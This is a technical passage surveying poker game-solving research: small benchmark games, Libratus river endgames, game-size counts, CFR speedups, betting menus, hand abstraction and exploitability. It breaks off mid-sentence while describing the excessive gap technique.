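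The exact solution gave later researchers a benchmark for new algorithms, and memory use was the obvious thing to improve. *A Fast Bundle-based Anytime Algorithm for Poker and other Convex Games* (2007) presents a method that repeatedly computes best responses for both players and uses them to build a model of the game. The paper tests it on a simplified hold'em with a maximum pot of 310, the same as in Rhode Island hold'em. The method found the value of the game to within 0.20 in a little over two hours, using less than 1.5 gigabytes of memory. An interior-point solver needed more than four days and 25 gigabytes for comparable bounds. An error of 0.20 is 2 percent of a first-round bet, which is loose by the standards researchers later applied to limit hold'em.

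Other researchers adapted the excessive gap technique, a gradient method, to poker and used the merged Rhode Island game as one of their test problems. It could handle trees of about 10^10 nodes, three orders of magnitude more than earlier solvers could. Kroer and colleagues later ran a version of it on the Libratus endgames.

According to Gilpin and Sandholm's *Better Automated Abstraction Techniques for Imperfect Information Games* (2007), GameShrink's lossless merging would still leave a linear program for Texas hold'em that is "way too large to solve", so programs for the full game had to use lossy card grouping.

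### Kuhn and Leduc poker

Two even smaller games are now more commonly used as tests. One is Kuhn poker, which has three cards (a jack, a queen and a king), a one-chip ante and a single one-chip bet. Kuhn solved it by hand in 1950. In equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, so programmers can check a new solver's result against an exact number. They can't check its strategy the same way, because there are infinitely many equilibria. The first player may bluff with the jack at any frequency from zero to one third, as long as they bet the king three times as often.

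Leduc hold'em adds a public card. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings, and each player gets one card. After a betting round, one public card is dealt, and a second round follows with larger bets. Each round allows at most two bets. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher card does. The game is usually said to have 288 information sets, which assumes that suits are interchangeable. It has 936 if all six cards count as different, so two papers can give different sizes for what is strategically the same game.

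| | Private cards each | Public cards | Betting rounds | Bet sizes | Where the ranges come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1 of 3 | none | 1 | fixed | the deal |
| Leduc hold'em | 1 of 6 | 1 | 2 | fixed | the deal and earlier betting |
| Rhode Island hold'em | 1 of 52 | 2 | 3 | fixed | the deal and earlier betting |
| No-limit river endgame | 2 of 52 | 5, all dealt | 1 | a chosen menu | an outside source |

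### What each kind of benchmark can test

Anyone can rebuild a miniature such as Leduc or Rhode Island hold'em exactly from a paragraph of rules, without any data. These games also include the opening round of betting, so the players' early decisions determine the ranges they hold later. If a player bluffs more in the first round of Rhode Island hold'em, the later rounds change for both players.

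That makes it possible to test a complete playing program. A researcher can let a program play the first two rounds from a rough blueprint and re-solve the last one, then calculate how much a best-responding opponent would win over the whole hand. That amount can't be calculated from a river endgame alone, because its opening deal is fixed. A river endgame also can't test semi-bluffing, because there are no cards left to improve a hand.

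The endgame has the advantage of keeping the details of the real game. Once the public cards are known, the last round of Rhode Island hold'em has 50 × 49, or 2,450, possible pairs of private cards, compared with 1,070,190 on a hold'em river. Real ranges are also uneven in ways that a small deck hardly reproduces, because some hands will almost certainly have folded earlier and others are overrepresented. A player can lose at most $155, or 15.5 first-round bets, in a hand of Rhode Island hold'em, while a player in the $500 Libratus endgame can lose another 197.5 big blinds on the river. A solver that handles very large possible losses badly could therefore do well on every miniature in the table and still struggle on the endgame.

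The standard small poker games have fixed bet sizes, so they also cannot be used to study which bets to include in a no-limit solver. Johanson discussed the need for a small testbed for abstraction research on large no-limit games more than a decade after Shi and Littman had made one for limit betting.

Rhode Island hold'em now seems to be mostly a historical reference. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* names it as the game where poker abstraction began, but its experiments use enlarged versions of two smaller games, Kuhn poker with 256 cards and Leduc hold'em with 13 ranks instead of three. The decks were presumably enlarged because three ranks leave so little to group. Shi and Littman's method is still used as a baseline in those experiments. It sorts the private cards by strength and cuts them into equal groups, and it generally produced less exploitable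 strategies than the paper's new technique.

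## How large these games are and why the size helps

### Counting hands and bets

The size of a river endgame depends on how many hands the players may hold and how many ways the betting can go. On any river, one player can hold 1,081 possible hands (47 × 46 / 2), and for each of these the other can hold 990 (45 × 44 / 2), which makes 1,070,190 possible deals.

The possible betting sequences depend on which bet sizes the game allows. Zhang and Sandholm allow only a few sizes. A first bet is half the pot, the full pot or all-in, and a raise is pot-sized or all-in. To make a pot-sized raise, a player calls and then adds as much as the pot now holds. Each such raise more than triples the bet, so players can make only a few before they run out of money.

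If the pot is 5 big blinds and each player has 197.5 left, a half-pot bet of 2.5 can be followed by pot-sized raises to 12.5, 42.5 and 132.5. A pot-sized bet of 5 can be followed by pot-sized raises to 20 and 65. The next raises, to 402.5 and 200 respectively, would exceed each player's stack, so there are seven bet amounts short of all-in, including the first bets. With a pot of 37.5 and 181.25 left, there are only four: 18.75 and 93.75 when the first bet is half the pot, and 37.5 and 150 when it is the full pot.

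Whatever the stacks, each player has four basic actions: checking, going all-in as a first bet, and folding or calling when the opponent does that. Every amount short of all-in adds six more. The player can bet or raise to that amount and then, if the opponent answers by going all-in, fold or call. If it is the opponent who bets that amount, the player can fold, call or go all-in. With $n$ amounts, each hand therefore has $4+6n$ sequences, and

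$$\text{total sequences} = (\text{hands in the two ranges}) \times (4+6n).$$

Seven amounts give 46 sequences per hand, and four give 28. One of Zhang and Sandholm's endgames with a 5-big-blind pot has 95,220 sequences, which is 46 for each of 2,070 hands. The endgame with the 37.5-big-blind pot has 47,152, or 28 for each of 1,684 hands. The small-pot game is about twice as large, mainly because deep stacks leave room for more raises. Its ranges are also wider, presumably because players fold more of their weak hands before a pot gets big. The formula gives a whole number of hands for all eight river endgames in the paper.

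Strategy size grows with the number of hands, and tree size with the number of deals. In *GPU-CFR*, a paper on running CFR on graphics processors, Li and Huang (2026) report 93,168,610 nodes for the $500 Libratus endgame. Apart from the opening deal, these nodes are 93 betting positions (the start, plus one for each of the players' 92 actions) for each of 1,001,813 deals. The paper also reports 194,556 information sets, counting one per player and hand at every position, even after the betting has ended. Zhang and Sandholm appear to use the same endgame, since both papers' counts imply 2,092 hands, but they report 96,232 sequences and 60.8 million payoffs. Anyone comparing sizes across papers therefore has to check what each paper counts.

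### From a small river to full no-limit hold'em

The smallest game in the table below is a river that Li and Huang built for timing tests, with 100 possible hands for each player, two bet sizes and no raises. The largest river endgames come from Kroer and colleagues. Their $3,750 endgame is nearly three times as large with the longer bet menu as with the short one. The information-set counts for Rhode Island and limit hold'em are from Bowling and colleagues, who count situations that differ only by a swap of suits as one.

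| Game | Size of the strategies | Size of the tree |
|---|---|---|
| River with 100 hands each, no raises | 3,000 information sets | 137,415 states |
| $3,750 Libratus river, short menu | 47,152 sequences | 23.1 million payoffs |
| $500 Libratus river, short menu | 96,232 sequences | 60.8 million payoffs |
| $3,750 Libratus river, long menu | 129,000 sequences | 54 million leaves |
| $2,100 Libratus river, long menu | 284,000 sequences | 176 million leaves |
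| Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 million information sets | 3.1 billion nodes |
| Limit hold'em | 1.38 × 10^13 information sets | 3.2 × 10^17 states |
| No-limit hold'em, competition version | about 10^161 decision points | 6.3 × 10^164 states |

The payoff counts are slightly lower than the number of leaves, because a tie pays zero and the software stores only nonzero entries.

### What solving limit hold'em took

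Limit hold'em is the largest game in the table that researchers have solved. The biggest comparable calculation before that solution, in 2012, handled a simplified version with 3.8 × 10^10 information sets. The full game has over 300 times as many, even after merging suits.

Storage was the first obstacle. CFR keeps a strategy and running regrets, which would have filled 262 terabytes at four bytes per number. Bowling and colleagues scaled the numbers, truncated them to integers and arranged them so that they compressed about 13 to 1. They also left out the average strategy. CFR's guarantee applies only to the average, but under CFR+ the current strategy also kept improving, and they measured it to be less exploitable than the average. The run used 10.9 terabytes of disk.

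They divided the game into 110,565 pieces, one for each combination of pre-flop betting, flop cards and flop betting. In a cluster of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each, 199 updated the pieces and one handled the start of the hand. In every iteration, the 199 sent the values of their pieces to the remaining computer, which then adjusted the early strategy. An iteration took 61 minutes on average. After 1,579 iterations, 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computation, the strategy's exploitability was below the threshold of 1 mbb/g. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes his part as tuning the run to balance solution quality, storage and computing time.

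By comparison, Zhang and Sandholm found a nearly exact solution to each of their eight river endgames in 1.5 to 10 minutes on a single core. The pieces of the limit calculation resemble endgames, but their ranges were not fixed, because the early strategy changed from one iteration to the next.

### Comparing a million pairs of hands quickly

Solving even a single river requires many hand comparisons. At each showdown, a solver must calculate how each hand fares against the opponent's whole range. It adds up the weights of the hands it beats, subtracts the weights of the hands that beat it, and multiplies by the money at stake. A hand's weight is the probability that the opponent holds it and has bet this way. Checking every pair of hands individually could take 1,070,190 comparisons for each showdown, and the $500 endgame with the short menu has 31 betting lines that end in one. CFR repeats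 this work in every iteration.

The public cards put all hands in a single order, which allows a shortcut. The solver sorts the hands once, then goes through them from weakest to strongest, keeping a running total of the opponent's weights. When it reaches a hand, the total is the weight of all weaker hands. A second pass, from strongest to weakest, gives the weight of all stronger hands.

These totals include hands the opponent cannot have because they contain one of the player's own cards, so the solver also keeps a running total for each card and subtracts the totals for the player's two cards.

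Here is an example with the public cards of the $500 endgame, 4♠ 8♥ 10♣ 9♥ 2♠, in which each player has one of the same five hands:

| Hand | Makes | Opponent's weight | Weight of weaker hands | Weight of stronger hands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A♦ K♦ | ace high | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | −0.4 |
| A♦ 9♦ | pair of nines | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10♦ 9♦ | two pair | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | +0.1 |
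| 10♦ 10♠ | three tens | 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Q♦ J♦ | straight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |

For a player holding the 10♦ and 9♦, the running total on the way up is 0.6. Half of that is the A♦ 9♦, which the opponent can't hold. This hand makes up the whole total for the 9♦, and the total for the 10♦ is zero, so the corrected weight is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. On the way down, the running total is 0.3 and the total for the 10♦ is 0.1, leaving 0.2. The difference between the two corrected weights is 0.1, so if each player has put in $300, the showdown contributes 0.1 × $300 = $30 to the value of the hand. Without the correction, it would contribute (0.6 − 0.3) × $300 = $90.

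The solver never subtracts the same hand twice, because the only hand that contains both of the player's cards is the player's own. When several hands tie, the solver reads the totals for all of them before adding any of their weights.

With these shortcuts, the work grows with the number of hands instead of the number of pairs of hands. Zhang and Sandholm estimate that this reduces time by a factor of about 1,326, the number of two-card hands in a full deck, but saves no memory. To estimate the speed of a solver without the shortcuts, they assume a more cautious factor of 500. In 2011, a fast best-response calculation that relies on the structure of poker also made it possible to measure the exploitability of programs for full limit hold'em.

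Most games don't allow this shortcut, which needs a single ranking of private hands that holds for both players, and hands that are independent apart from a simple conflict such as a shared card. In Battleship, another of Zhang and Sandholm's test games, the outcome of a shot depends on exactly where the ships are, so no ranking of layouts from weakest to strongest would predict it. Kroer and colleagues left the shortcut out of their solvers for this reason, arguing that the results would then be more informative about games in general. Running times with the shortcut are useful to someone writing poker software, but they make a river endgame look much easier to solve than a game of the same size without this structure.

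### The case for endgames, and where it is weak

River endgames are practical benchmarks partly because a poker-specific solver needs little memory to run them. On Zhang and Sandholm's eight rivers, a poker-specific version of discounted CFR used between 389 and 572 megabytes. Solvers that store the whole tree need far more. Li and Huang's solver takes 8.9 gigabytes of GPU memory for the $3,750 endgame, and LiteEFG, an open-source library for many kinds of games, needs 24.4 gigabytes just to load that endgame from a file. Li and Huang didn't try LiteEFG on the $500 endgame, where loading the file would have taken up most of the test. An ordinary laptop could therefore run the poker-specific solver but not LiteEFG.

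River endgames are also small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the program can work backwards from the ends of the betting and find the best action for every hand in one pass through the tree. The result is exact only for the specified ranges and bet sizes, because the best response cannot use any other bet size.

Researchers can still lose this exactness in how they measure error. In *Learning not to Regret*, Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to speed up equilibrium-finding on a river with 61,617 information sets. They measured one player's exploitability, which requires the value of the game, and estimated that value with CFR+. In their test on a single fixed river, the estimate came from a solution with a Nash gap of about 1.6 × 10^-5, where 1 is each player's share of the starting pot. Their best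 strategies had errors of about the same size, so the curves flattened there and could not show further improvement. Measuring the Nash gap of a pair of strategies avoids this problem.

Rounding can also affect results, because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences can change the course of a CFR run. In Li and Huang's test on their small river, 4 of 20 identical runs ended with an exploitability 0.6 percent away from the rest. That gap is too small to affect a comparison between solvers that differ by a factor of ten, but it could reverse the ranking of two that are nearly equal.

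A linear program can supply a reference answer. After compressing the payoff matrix, Zhang and Sandholm reached Nash gaps of at most 1.8 × 10^-7 big blinds, over 5,000 times smaller than the usual target of 1 mbb. As with Kuhn poker, a researcher can check a new solver's value for the game against this answer, but not its strategy. Without the compression, the same software needed 2.1 to 5.7 gigabytes for seven of the endgames and failed to solve the eighth within an hour.

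Libratus also had to solve endgames like these during its matches, and Kroer and colleagues describe the computation as essentially the same whether the program re-solves safely or unsafely. Benchmarks differ from real play mainly in the time allowed. A program at the table has seconds, while some benchmark runs last for minutes or hours, so the solver that is ahead at the end of a long run may not be the best one to play with. Libratus began re-solving on the turn, where each pair of hands leaves 44 possible river cards, so a river endgame is the easiest version of the task it faced.

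Other researchers can rebuild an endgame from its cards, pot, ranges and allowed bet sizes, but small details can change the game without anyone noticing. When Li and Huang rebuilt their small river in OpenSpiel, they had to set the stacks below their real size, because OpenSpiel would otherwise have offered all-in as a third bet size and made the game larger. They also had to match the order in which the two programs listed hands and actions. After these changes, the rebuilt game had the same deals as the original and the same payoff at every ending.

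Another mistake was harder to see. Li and Huang passed their games to an outside solver through a piece of code that at first labelled actions by the node they led to. Those labels differ from state to state, so the solver could choose different actions in situations that a player can't tell apart. The number of nodes was still correct. In Kuhn poker, the error made the solver's exploitability look more than 100 times better than it was. They caught it by comparing game values. If two solvers have found strategies for the same game with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then

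$$|v_1-v_2| \le \mathrm{gap}_1+\mathrm{gap}_2,$$

because each value is within its own Nash gap of the true one. A larger difference means that they are not solving the same game. The test needs only two numbers from each solver, so it works on trees too large to compare node by node. Passing it doesn't prove that the games are identical, since different games can have similar values.

Zhang and Sandholm's sequence count for a Libratus river with a $3,750 pot and the short menu implies 1,684 hands in the two ranges, while Li and Huang's implies 1,687. The two teams may have used different endgames, or one may have dropped three very unlikely hands.

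Finally, these endgames use real poker hands and real payoffs. Kroer and colleagues' versions have no card abstraction, so the solver treats every hand in the ranges separately. The betting is much less realistic. In the $500 endgame, the first player may bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $19,750, and the short menu keeps only three of these 19,651 bets ($250, $500 and $19,750).

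## Which bets and which hands the benchmark keeps

A no-limit solver needs a short list of bets, and in games larger than a single river it usually needs a short list of hands too. *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games* (Sandholm, 2015) describes both as restrictions on the players' strategies. River benchmarks mostly keep every hand but allow only some bets, and each research group has chosen a different set.

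### One pot, several betting menus

The Libratus endgame with a $3,750 pot has been used with at least three sets of allowed bet sizes. In 2018 Kroer and colleagues used the set they attribute to Libratus. Libratus moves first and may bet 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the pot, or go all-in. With $18,125 left, a bet of eight times the pot is impossible, so six opening bets remain. If Libratus checks, the opponent may bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, or go all-in. Libratus also has more raise sizes, with up to five after it checks and faces a bet, compared with two for an opponent facing an opening bet.

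The discounted-CFR experiments of 2019 allowed both players a first bet of half-pot, pot or all-in, and a raise of pot or all-in. Zhang and Sandholm used the same options in 2020 so that their results would be comparable with the earlier ones. In 2026 Wang and colleagues built their own tree, with two sizes for first bets and two for raises, and noted that it was "not the betting abstraction used in the original benchmark curves". Two of their sizes, 1.5 and 3 times the pot, were not among the earlier options.

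| Menu | First player's opening bets (× pot) | Second player's bets after a check (× pot) | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroer and colleagues, 2018 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, all-in | 0.5, 0.75, 1, all-in | about 129,000 |
| Discounted CFR, 2019; Zhang and Sandholm, 2020 | 0.5, 1, all-in | 0.5, 1, all-in | 47,152 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 0.25, 1 | 1.5, 3 | – |

There is good evidence that the situation is the same in 2018 and 2020. Zhang and Sandholm solved one state with two bet menus, calling it "River 7" with the short menu and "endgame A" with Libratus's menu. Endgame A's 129,222 sequences and 53.6 million payoffs agree with the rounded figures that Kroer and colleagues give for "Endgame 7". The link to Subgame 4, the name used in 2019 and 2026, is likely but less certain. The pot and stacks match, but the hand counts differ slightly from those in Li and Huang's graphics-processor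 paper, and the difference is still unexplained.

Zhang and Sandholm also tested an "endgame B", which is endgame A with the starting pot doubled. The larger pot leaves room for fewer raises, which shrinks the game to 61,062 sequences. The label "no-limit subgame" can also cover games that are even less like real poker. In Li and Huang's turn subgame, each player holds one of only 12 hands, out of the 1,128 possible on a real turn.

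Scores from these games are not comparable, because the games allow different bets. On endgame A, Zhang and Sandholm set a target gap of 0.00684 in rescaled units, or 0.51 mbb. On River 7, discounted CFR reached 0.49 mbb. The two figures are nearly equal, but the opponent used to test the strategy can sometimes bet twice the pot on endgame A and never can on River 7. A result on "the $3,750 endgame" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the bet sizes allowed.

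### Ways to group hands

Suit equivalence is the safest way to reduce the number of hands, since swapping suits throughout a deal changes nothing. It accounted for most of the reduction when GameShrink was applied to Rhode Island hold'em, but it leaves too many hands in Texas hold'em. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (Fu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.4 billion combinations of private and public cards on the river after merging suits. Programs for the full game therefore use lossy grouping, which combines hands that are best played differently.

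The simplest lossy method sorts hands by their chance of beating a random hand, averaged over the public cards still to come. As with Shi and Littman's bins, this can put a flush draw together with a hand that is always mediocre. Potential-aware grouping separates them by how they may develop. It works backwards from the river and describes each earlier hand by its probabilities of moving into each of the next round's groups. Suppose the river has three groups, whose hands win 100, 30 and 0 percent of the time. A draw might have the probabilities (0.3, 0, 0.7) and a mediocre hand (0, 1, 0). Both win 30 percent of the time, but their descriptions are far apart.

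Many programs also let a player forget earlier information, which researchers call imperfect recall. Forgetting frees memory for finer distinctions about the current round. Fu and colleagues use Leduc hold'em to show a drawback it can have. In the second round, three possible private ranks and three possible public ranks make nine combinations. Grouping them by how many of the opponent's four possible cards they beat, tie and lose to leaves three groups. A jack with a public queen and a queen with a public jack end up together, since each ties with one card and loses to three. The program must then play both the same way, although an opponent who stayed in after the first round may be more likely to hold a queen than a jack, and so more likely to have paired a public queen than a public jack. Keeping the hand's first-round group as well would split the nine combinations into seven groups.

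Grouping hands only by their present and future results loses the most distinctions on the river. In limit hold'em, it can separate hands into 2,337,912 classes on the turn but only 20,687 on the river. With no cards to come, each hand is described only by how many of the 990 possible opposing hands it beats, ties and loses to, and many hands share the same three counts. Fu and colleagues find that adding the groups from all earlier rounds raises the number of river classes to 638,585,633.

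Hands don't need to be grouped in a single river endgame. Each player has at most 1,081 possible hands, few enough for a solver with the sorted-hand shortcut to treat each one separately. Grouping them would save little and introduce error.

Claudico grouped hands on the river in its 2015 matches because it used general linear-programming software during play, and each extra hand made the linear program larger. According to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Claudico computed each hand's equity against the opponent's range, grouped each player's hands by equity and then solved the smaller game exactly.

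Equity doesn't account for what a player's own cards imply about the opponent's. Suppose the public cards are J♠ 10♠ 4♠ K♣ Q♥. The hands 3♣ 2♣ and 3♠ 2♣ are equally worthless at showdown, so Claudico put them in the same group. But a player with the 3♠ knows that the opponent can't have it, which cuts the number of flush hands the opponent could hold from 45 to 36. That makes 3♠ 2♣ a better bluff, especially for a very large bet that only the strongest hands will call. In one hand of the match, on a board with three spades, Claudico bluffed about $19,000 into a pot of about $1,700 without holding a spade. Its designers removed the largest river bets from its options partway through the match. One of the professionals later told them that the humans' own analysis had found those bets profitable.

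### Exploitability inside and outside the simplified game

A strategy from a simplified game has two different exploitabilities. Let $Y$ be the set of all the opponent's strategies in the original game, and $Y'$ the smaller set that the simplified game allows. For player 1's strategy $x$,

$$e_{\text{inside}}(x)=v'-\min_{y\in Y'}u(x,y),\qquad e_{\text{outside}}(x)=v^*-\min_{y\in Y}u(x,y),$$

where $v'$ is the value of the simplified game and $v^*$ that of the original. To measure the second, the researcher first has to carry the strategy back. With grouped hands this is easy, because every hand plays the strategy of its group. With missing bets, someone must also decide how the program answers a bet that it has no strategy for.

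The winner-or-loser game shows how much exploitability inside the menu can differ from exploitability outside it. Suppose the pot is 1, the only bet size is 1, and the bettor holds a winner half the time. Calling half the time limits the bettor to an average of 0.75, so the caller's exploitability inside the game is zero. Suppose the real rules also allow a bet of 4, which the caller treats as a bet of 1. The bettor bets 4 with every winner and collects the pot plus, on average, half the bet, or 3 in total. Losing hands still earn nothing, so the bettor averages 1.5. A caller who had solved the larger game would call the big bet one time in five and limit the bettor to 0.9. The first caller's exploitability outside the menu is therefore 0.6, or 60 percent of the pot.

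River benchmarks without card grouping fall in between. The best-responding opponent can treat each of their hands separately but can make only the bets on the menu. When Kroer and colleagues or Zhang and Sandholm report an error below 1 mbb, they are measuring error within the menu. That is the right measure for comparing two solvers on the same menu, but it doesn't show how the strategy would do against an opponent who may bet any whole number of dollars, and running the solver longer wouldn't show that either. Sandholm notes that a solver can even overfit, tailoring a strategy to the simplified game in ways that make it worse in the original.

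### When a finer game gives a worse strategy

A more detailed simplification of a game does not always produce a better strategy. Sandholm credits Waugh and colleagues with showing in 2009 that a strategy from a finer abstraction can be worse in the original game than one from a strictly coarser abstraction.

A made-up game with two plays illustrates why. A safe play wins 1 chip whatever the opponent does. A risky play wins 2 chips unless the opponent raises, in which case it loses 5. Two simplified versions of this game both leave out the raise. The coarse version has only the safe play, which is also the equilibrium play in the original game, so the solver's strategy has zero exploitability there. The finer version adds the risky play. The solver correctly prefers it because the opponent can't raise in that version, and its strategy still has zero exploitability within the simplified game.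 In the original game, the opponent raises and the player loses 5 instead of winning 1, so the exploitability is 6.

The added detail does harm here because the opponent's options are still incomplete. Fu and colleagues prove a version of an earlier theorem that rules this out when only one player's hands are grouped, the opponent has the full set of strategies, and neither player forgets anything. Under those conditions, a finer grouping does not make the equilibrium strategy of the player with grouped hands more exploitable. Every strategy that the coarse grouping permits is still available in the finer one, and the solver already chooses the strategy that does best against the real worst-case opponent, so having more strategies to choose from cannot make the result worse.

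Large games rarely meet those conditions, because leaving one player's hands ungrouped takes too much memory. Fu and colleagues describe the harmful cases as rare. Sandholm reports that in limit hold'em, where researchers can measure exploitability in the full game, finer groupings have generally given less exploitable strategies. But the groups still have to be sensible. In the 256-card Kuhn poker experiments of *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, adding groups did not improve strategies when the cards were assigned to groups at random.

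The same risk applies to betting menus, so the longer 2018 menu does not necessarily give a better strategy for real poker than the short one. To find out, a researcher would have to test both strategies against an opponent who has a wider choice of bets than either menu offers.

### Bets outside the menu

A program at the table usually treats a bet that its strategy doesn't cover as one of the two nearest sizes on the menu, and picks between them at random with suitable probabilities. Let $A$ be the nearest smaller size, $B$ the nearest larger one and $x$ the actual bet, all as multiples of the pot. Claudico used a rule called the pseudo-harmonic mapping, which treats the bet as $A$ with probability

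$$f(x)=\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. If an opponent bets $100 into a $500 pot, $x$ is 0.2. With $A=0$ (a check) and $B=0.25$, the program treats the bet as a check one time in six.

The formula comes from solved poker games such as the winner-or-loser game, where the caller should call a bet of $x$ with probability $1/(1+x)$. If the menu contains bets of 1 and 4, the caller calls them one half and one fifth of the time. A bet of 2 gives $f(2)=4/9$, so the overall calling frequency is

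$$\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac59\cdot\tfrac15=\tfrac13,$$

exactly what the solution for a bet of 2 requires. In this small game the mapping removes the error completely.

In the $500 Libratus endgame, a bet halfway between the pot and all-in is about 20 times the pot. A mapping based on plain distance would treat it as a pot-sized bet half the time, while the pseudo-harmonic mapping does so less than 5 percent of the time. Sandholm reports that the pseudo-harmonic mapping was also less exploitable than earlier mappings in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and that most of the leading competition teams adopted it. He still calls the mapping of bets a significant weakness that leaves even the best no-limit programs of the time "highly exploitable by clever bet sizing".

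Two of Claudico's hands show how the damage builds up. In one, it folded an ace and a four before the flop after putting in almost $10,000 of its $20,000. It had treated the opponent's raise as smaller than it was, so it played as if it had put in only about $7,000. It needed to win about 25 percent of the time to justify calling, and it would have won about 33 percent of the time against the opponent's pair of nines. In the other, a professional made a flop raise slightly below the smallest size on Claudico's menu. The mapping treated the raise as a call, which had about a 3 percent chance of happening. By the turn, Claudico had put in about three quarters of its stack. It had paired the highest public card and could still complete a flush, but it folded because it was using a strategy for a much smaller pot. One of the professionals went over both hands with a designer and agreed that the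 plays were reasonable for the pot Claudico had assumed.

Better menus reduce such errors but can't remove them, because any menu small enough to compute with has gaps. Some programs, including versions from the University of Alberta, make a bet they would otherwise avoid so that the real pot matches the assumed one again. River benchmarks exclude this problem because players in the endgame can't make unlisted bets.

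### Automatic abstraction in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to group hands with less expert effort or less loss. Fu and colleagues tested their hand classes, which keep history, on Numeral211 hold'em, a game they designed for the purpose. It has a 40-card deck, one private card for each player, two public cards and three betting rounds. They chose three rounds because forgetting the history does little harm in games with two. Treating suits as interchangeable leaves 62,020 classes in the last round. Grouping by results alone leaves 3,957, and adding the history raises the number to 51,228.

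Fu and colleagues solved the game with one player's hands grouped and then with both players' hands grouped, and measured exploitability in the original game each time. The history-keeping classes performed almost as well as the lossless ones, and the 3,957 classes without history did much worse. Two standard methods, one based on the average chance of winning and one potential-aware, did worse still with 396 groups in the last round. These results favour keeping history, but the history-keeping version also had 13 times as many last-round classes as the version without it. Fu and colleagues do not yet have an algorithm that keeps history within a chosen number of groups, which a program with limited memory would need.

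*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5.5, to choose the features by which hands are grouped. Given a description of the game, the model proposes a few features, such as how close a hand is to the best possible one or how easily a later card could beat it. For each feature, it describes what scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean, so that separate batches of hands are scored consistently. It then scores every hand. Ordinary software drops features that barely vary or duplicate each other, and a clustering algorithm forms the groups. The method needs no code for evaluating poker hands.

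The researchers tested the method on the two Libratus turn endgames. For each number of groups, they ran it ten times, solved the grouped game with discounted CFR and applied the strategy to the game with all hands separate. The table compares the average exploitability there, as a percentage of the pot, with that of grouping hands by average chance of winning.

| Turn cards | Groups | Language-model features | Average chance of winning |
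|---|---|---|---|
| 7♦ 9♥ 9♣ 10♣ | 20 | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| | 50 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| | 100 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 10♠ 6♥ A♥ 7♣ | 20 | 13.59 | 10.88 |
| | 50 | 4.83 | 5.92 |
| | 100 | 1.02 | 2.56 |

The new method cut exploitability by about 62 percent with 100 groups, but did worse than the old one with 20, apparently because too few useful features sometimes survived the filtering. Grouping hands by chance of winning is also the weaker of the two standard methods. With 50 groups, a potential-aware method that calculates equities exactly had exploitabilities of 0.53 and 2.54 percent, roughly half the language model's figures or less. The result also depends on the model. With 100 groups, features from the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B gave strategies 2.0 and 3.7 times as exploitable as the old method's.

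The best figure in the table, 0.36 percent of the pot, is still far from the usual target of 1 mbb for a solution. The smaller of the two turn pots is 5 big blinds, so 0.36 percent is at least 18 mbb. These tests measure exploitability outside the hand groups, but the Libratus data contain no betting menu, so the tests are presumably limited to a menu the researchers chose.

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about poker, so Li and Huang also invented a game, ROVER Trials, that could not have been in any model's training data. Each player secretly holds a rover with scores for power and grip and one favourite terrain. The players bet, the terrain is revealed, they bet again, and the rover that travels farther wins. A rover that is outstanding on one terrain in five can have the same average distance as a steady one, much as a flush draw can have the same average strength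 as a mediocre hand. Strategies that grouped rovers using features from GPT-5.5 were less exploitable than those that grouped them by average distance, by 8 percent with 5 groups and 34 percent with 30. They were roughly as exploitable as strategies that used a potential-aware grouping.

The word-embedding method uses records of play instead of a description of the game. It treats each deal or action as a word and each hand as a sentence, so cards that lead to similar play get similar vectors. For 256-card Kuhn poker, the researchers first solved the game and then generated a billion hands from the solution. The nearest neighbours of card 127 were all between 119 and 126, though the method was not given the cards' ranking. But a game that one can already solve doesn't need abstraction. The paper suggests using human games instead, or embeddings from general-purpose language models, which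 need no records of play.

All three projects group cards or other private information and leave the choice of bets to the researcher. Sandholm describes automatic methods from 2011 and 2012 that adjust bet sizes repeatedly while solving, and a later one that provably converges to the best sizes under certain conditions. But the three bet menus for the $3,750 endgame are fixed lists, and two of them have only two or three opening bets.

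## What solver comparisons on river endgames found

When Libratus played its matches in 2017, CFR+ was the fastest practical way to solve an endgame. Since then, researchers have used the Libratus endgames to compare CFR+ with a first-order method, discounted versions of CFR and linear programming. More recently, they have used them to time CFR on graphics processors. Which solver performed best often depended on what the researchers measured, how exact an answer they wanted, and how much poker-specific code they used.

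### The excessive gap technique, 2018

First-order methods improve both strategies by following the gradient of the payoff. Their guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, much faster than CFR's $1/\sqrt{T}$. Poker programs still used CFR, which Kroer and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of implementing first-order methods and a decade of improvements to CFR. Nobody had yet tried a first-order method on a poker game that people play.

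The excessive gap technique replaces best responses with smoothed ones. An exact best response can flip from always calling to always folding after a tiny change in the opponent's strategy. The smoothed version subtracts a penalty for uneven mixing from the payoff, multiplied by a weight $\mu$. At a player's last decision, the player then takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{v/\mu}$, where $v$ is the action's payoff. Suppose folding is worth $0, calling $60 and raising $90. With $\mu=30$ the player raises about 71 percent of the time, and with $\mu=10$ about 95 percent.

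The technique keeps a pair of strategies $(x,y)$ that satisfies

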